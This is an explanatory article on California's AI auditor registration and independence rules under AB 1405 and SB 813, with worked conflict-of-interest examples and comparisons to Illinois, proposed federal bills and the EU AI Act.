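As enacted, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law, and an AI auditor as a person or firm that assesses AI on behalf of someone else. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

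Covered audits leave out most of the testing that businesses buy. Resaro's accuracy tests, Gray Swan's attacks and the AIUC-1 certificate don't check whether a company complies with Californian law, so those firms could keep selling them without registering. The clearest candidates for covered audits are audits of frontier labs, because California's SB 53 requires the largest labs to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Accenture's evaluators are supposed to check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. If that counts as a covered audit in 2029, Accenture will have to explain why its large Claude business would not affect its judgement.

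The law doesn't define "audit", so a firm might try to avoid the rules by selling a "readiness review". The agency can write regulations to close that gap and to clarify whether a company's own compliance team has to register. The ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit, but legislators probably meant only those who work for a third party.

To register, an auditor gives the agency its contact details, any certifications, the laws it audits against and a description of its services. It also submits its standard procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about accuracy. The law requires an auditor's team to be competent, but the auditor doesn't have to prove this before registering, whereas Singapore's accreditation scheme checks competence. California will publish a disclaimer that registration is not an endorsement, but buyers may well overlook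 it.

The auditor's report must cover the scope and results of the audit, the evidence behind them, and whether the client has followed its own safety procedures. Where appropriate, it must suggest a remedy for each fault. It must also describe anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years, but has to give a copy only to the client.

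Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that brought some of the dates forward.

| Step | Deadline in the statute | Deadline after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Agency sets up the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered covered audits begins | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives a December date for the register. Mondaq gives 1 May in one place and 1 December in another. Either way, registration will be voluntary for auditors for at least the first year.

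### The independence rules

A registered auditor can't audit a client if it has a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as such a relationship, so the client can still choose and pay its auditor. Auditors also can't evaluate anything they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.

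Two rules apply to individuals. An auditor can't assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked for the client and had a material role in the subject of the audit. People working on an audit also can't seek or accept a job with the client until they have finished. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait another 12 months. The final law lets them apply the day after they finish, so anyone who wants to work for the client still has a reason to be lenient.

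Licensed accountants can meet most of these requirements by following their own profession's rules, which also cover independence. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy.

The agency may investigate other auditors when it receives a complaint. It can remove offenders from the register after giving them a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, and it can refer cases to the Attorney General. AB 1405 itself sets no fines.

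Relying on complaints has worked badly in New York City and could in California too, because a client with a lenient auditor has no reason to complain. The most useful complaints may come from the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends safeguards that AB 1405 does not require, including peer review, published disciplinary decisions and, once insurers offer it, professional indemnity cover.

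### A consultant that wants to audit its client

Suppose a firm helps a hospital choose an AI system that drafts messages to patients. It writes the hospital's procedures for using the system, then sells the hospital monitoring software for $200,000 a year. Suppose also that state law requires a notice on any AI-written message that no clinician has checked. In 2029 the firm offers to audit the hospital's AI for $50,000.

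| Service | Is it a covered audit? | May the firm sell it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on which system to buy | No | Yes |
| Monitoring software | No | Yes |
| A count of medical errors in 500 drafts | Probably not | Yes |
| A check that the notice procedure meets state law | Yes | No, because the firm wrote the procedure |
| A check of legally required controls on a billing tool that the firm has never worked on | Yes | Doubtful, because of its income from the software |

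The error count would be a covered audit if state law required the hospital to control such errors and the firm was checking those controls. Otherwise, the firm can sell the count even though it recommended the system and has an interest in a good result.

The billing tool is a harder case because the firm would not be reviewing its own work. But it earns four times as much from the software as it would from the audit, and a hospital annoyed by an unfavourable report could cancel its subscription. Most people would expect that to affect the firm's judgement. The law sets no threshold, so it is unclear whether a $5,000 subscription would also rule the firm out. Setting up a sister company to do the audit probably wouldn't help, since shared owners would still have an interest in the software.

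If the firm hired the hospital's head of AI in March 2029, it could not assign that person to audit the hospital's AI until March 2030. The same person could audit a different hospital's AI immediately.

The firm would have more freedom if it had done the audit first. It could have recommended repairs in its report, and nothing in the law clearly prevents it from selling those repairs to the hospital afterwards. But it could not audit them the following year. Many assurance providers now sell both tests and repairs, and for covered audits they will have to choose one role with each client.

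### Why the laws don't require audits

California's legislators had proposed requiring audits in at least three earlier bills, including SB 53, but removed the requirement each time, according to *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee quotes a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups that called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and complained that auditors had no common standards or professional rules. The committee concluded that this was the main obstacle to mandatory audits, and that the state should therefore first decide who may audit and how.

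BSA, a software trade association, objected that policymakers should establish where independent verification is needed before regulating the organisations that might do it. Together, the two objections would prevent the state from starting, because it could not require audits without standards or write standards without an established need for audits. But BSA also warned that state approval of IVOs could lead people to expect an IVO's approval where another check would work better. That could happen if large customers start asking every vendor for it.

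The Chamber also doubted that the seven-member commission in an earlier version of SB 813 could write standards for every industry that uses AI. The final law replaces the commission with the Government Operations Agency, which must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency will set criteria for IVOs based partly on existing standards, and each applicant will propose its own tests and metrics. This makes the scheme easier to start, but two IVOs could test the same model differently and reach different conclusions.

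Many observers expect audits to become compulsory. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Until audits are compulsory, auditors need customers who choose to pay for them. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author, describes the bill's framework as voluntary.

### What an audit does in a lawsuit

The first version of SB 813, from 2025, would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification voluntarily. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. To win, the person suing would have had to produce enough evidence to overturn that presumption.

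Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of facing a $20 million lawsuit, and a 50% chance of losing it. Its expected loss is $1 million a year. If certification cut its chance of losing to 20%, the expected loss would fall to $400,000, so the certificate would be worth $600,000 a year. That would pay for a thorough examination, and careful companies would have some certainty about how a court would treat them. Certifiers would also have had to withdraw certificates from systems that no longer met their requirements.

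The case against the presumption is that the developer would receive the $600,000 benefit whether or not certification made its model safer, so it would have good reason to look for the easiest certifier. The presumption would disadvantage injured people, who would have to prove carelessness inside a company whose records they had never seen. A certificate could also protect a developer from claims about a fault that the certifier had never tested for.

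Legislators dropped the presumption when they rewrote the bill around IVOs. Under the June 2026 version, an audit gave companies no benefit in court. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), adds that an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. It also states that failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

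Mondaq's guide says this provision's meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in a company's favour. An audit that reduced the developer's chance of losing from 50% to 45% would be worth $100,000 a year, much less than the original presumption. An audit could also work against a company. If an auditor warned the hospital that a third of its AI-written messages lacked the required notice, and the hospital did nothing, a patient's lawyer would want to show the court that report. The auditor must keep the report for ten years, so a company that doesn't intend to fix its faults may be safer in court without an audit.

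### The risk of lenient verifiers

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member who wrote AB 1405, worries about auditors' independence. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she says she has heard from evaluators who are careful about what they say because they want companies "to let us back in". Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists makes the same comparison to credit ratings before the 2008 crisis that Zeltser made about AIUC.

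SB 813's designers reply that the state will supervise the competition. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported the bill, told the Assembly committee that the state would set the outcomes it wanted, such as safety and privacy, and qualified experts would verify them. An IVO can charge market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. It must stay free of the client's control and report changes in its funding that affect its independence. The agency can withdraw an IVO's status for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor work, so an IVO that sold easy approvals to even one client would risk its whole business.

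This is a reasonable answer if the agency can find out which IVOs are lenient. Each IVO must report every year on its methods, governance and funding, but the law doesn't require it to disclose how many clients failed or how many later had serious incidents. Singapore's accreditation scheme has a similar gap. The rule on fees also doesn't address repeat business. Suppose two IVOs examine similar models and charge the same, but one finds serious faults in 30% of them and the other in only 5%. A developer with doubts about its model would have reason to hire the second. The agency could make leniency easier to detect by asking for such figures in its criteria for IVOs.

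### What the governor's experts recommended

Newsom's order also asked for advice on stronger rules for frontier labs, including whether IVOs should work inside them. Four experts advised on the resulting report: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsom released the 85-page report in Washington on 18 November and called it a template for federal law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

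The report recommends that the state require independent testing and set the minimum standards itself. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) explains that testing and verification would continue through training, development and deployment. The state could also order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

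The biggest changes for auditors would be state licensing and assignment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. The state would also consider having officials assign auditors to companies. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that assignment would relieve much of the pressure on auditors to please the labs.

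Another proposal would add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors and use the money for CalCompute, a public computing project. If audits were voluntary, this would discourage companies from buying them. If they were compulsory, a company could still reduce the charge by buying the cheapest audit that met the rules, so a charge based on revenue would be better.

Bauer-Kahan argues that strong legal requirements can stop companies from treating tests as a show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replies that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are tested only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. New York City's experience supports O'Shaughnessy, but its law was also vague and weakly enforced. Clearer duties and an auditor that the company didn't choose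 might produce a better result.

The report covers only catastrophic risks, so its recommendations would not require an audit of the hospital's message system or a company's hiring software. Its co-authors argue that auditors with state credentials would later make it easier to examine other harms.

The recommendations are not yet law. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office. CalMatters quotes Becerra committing to incident reporting and shutdown powers, so compulsory audits may come later.

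### Laws that do require audits

Illinois has gone further than California with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the auditor gets access to all materials reasonably needed for the audit. The report must describe any material failure to comply with the law, assess the company's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest among the audit staff. State officials can obtain the report, and the company must publish a summary.

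The developer still hires the auditor, and the audit mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its own safety framework. A lab could therefore do well by following a framework that promises little. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Since both are based in San Francisco, Illinois may create more work for California's new IVOs than California does.

Members of Congress have proposed similar federal duties. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two representatives released in June 2026, would require large frontier developers to have a federally licensed IVO check them twice a year. A federal centre would receive the results and could discipline IVOs, so it would have some of the evidence of lenient IVOs that California's agency may lack. The Frontier Act, a separate bill, would also add testing requirements to federal law. According to Tam in *United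 States*, none of the congressional proposals on frontier AI has yet become law.

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements, before a company sells the system. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit scoring, providers do the assessment themselves. They review their own quality management and technical documents, sign a declaration and put the CE mark on the product. Outside examiners, called notified bodies, are involved mainly with some biometric systems and with products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

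The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Under the EU's rules, a vendor of hiring software can approve its own product, whereas an employer that uses the same software in New York City must get an outside audit. In the EU, a notified body has usually examined the maker of a hospital's X-ray software, but probably not the maker of a system that drafts routine messages to patients.
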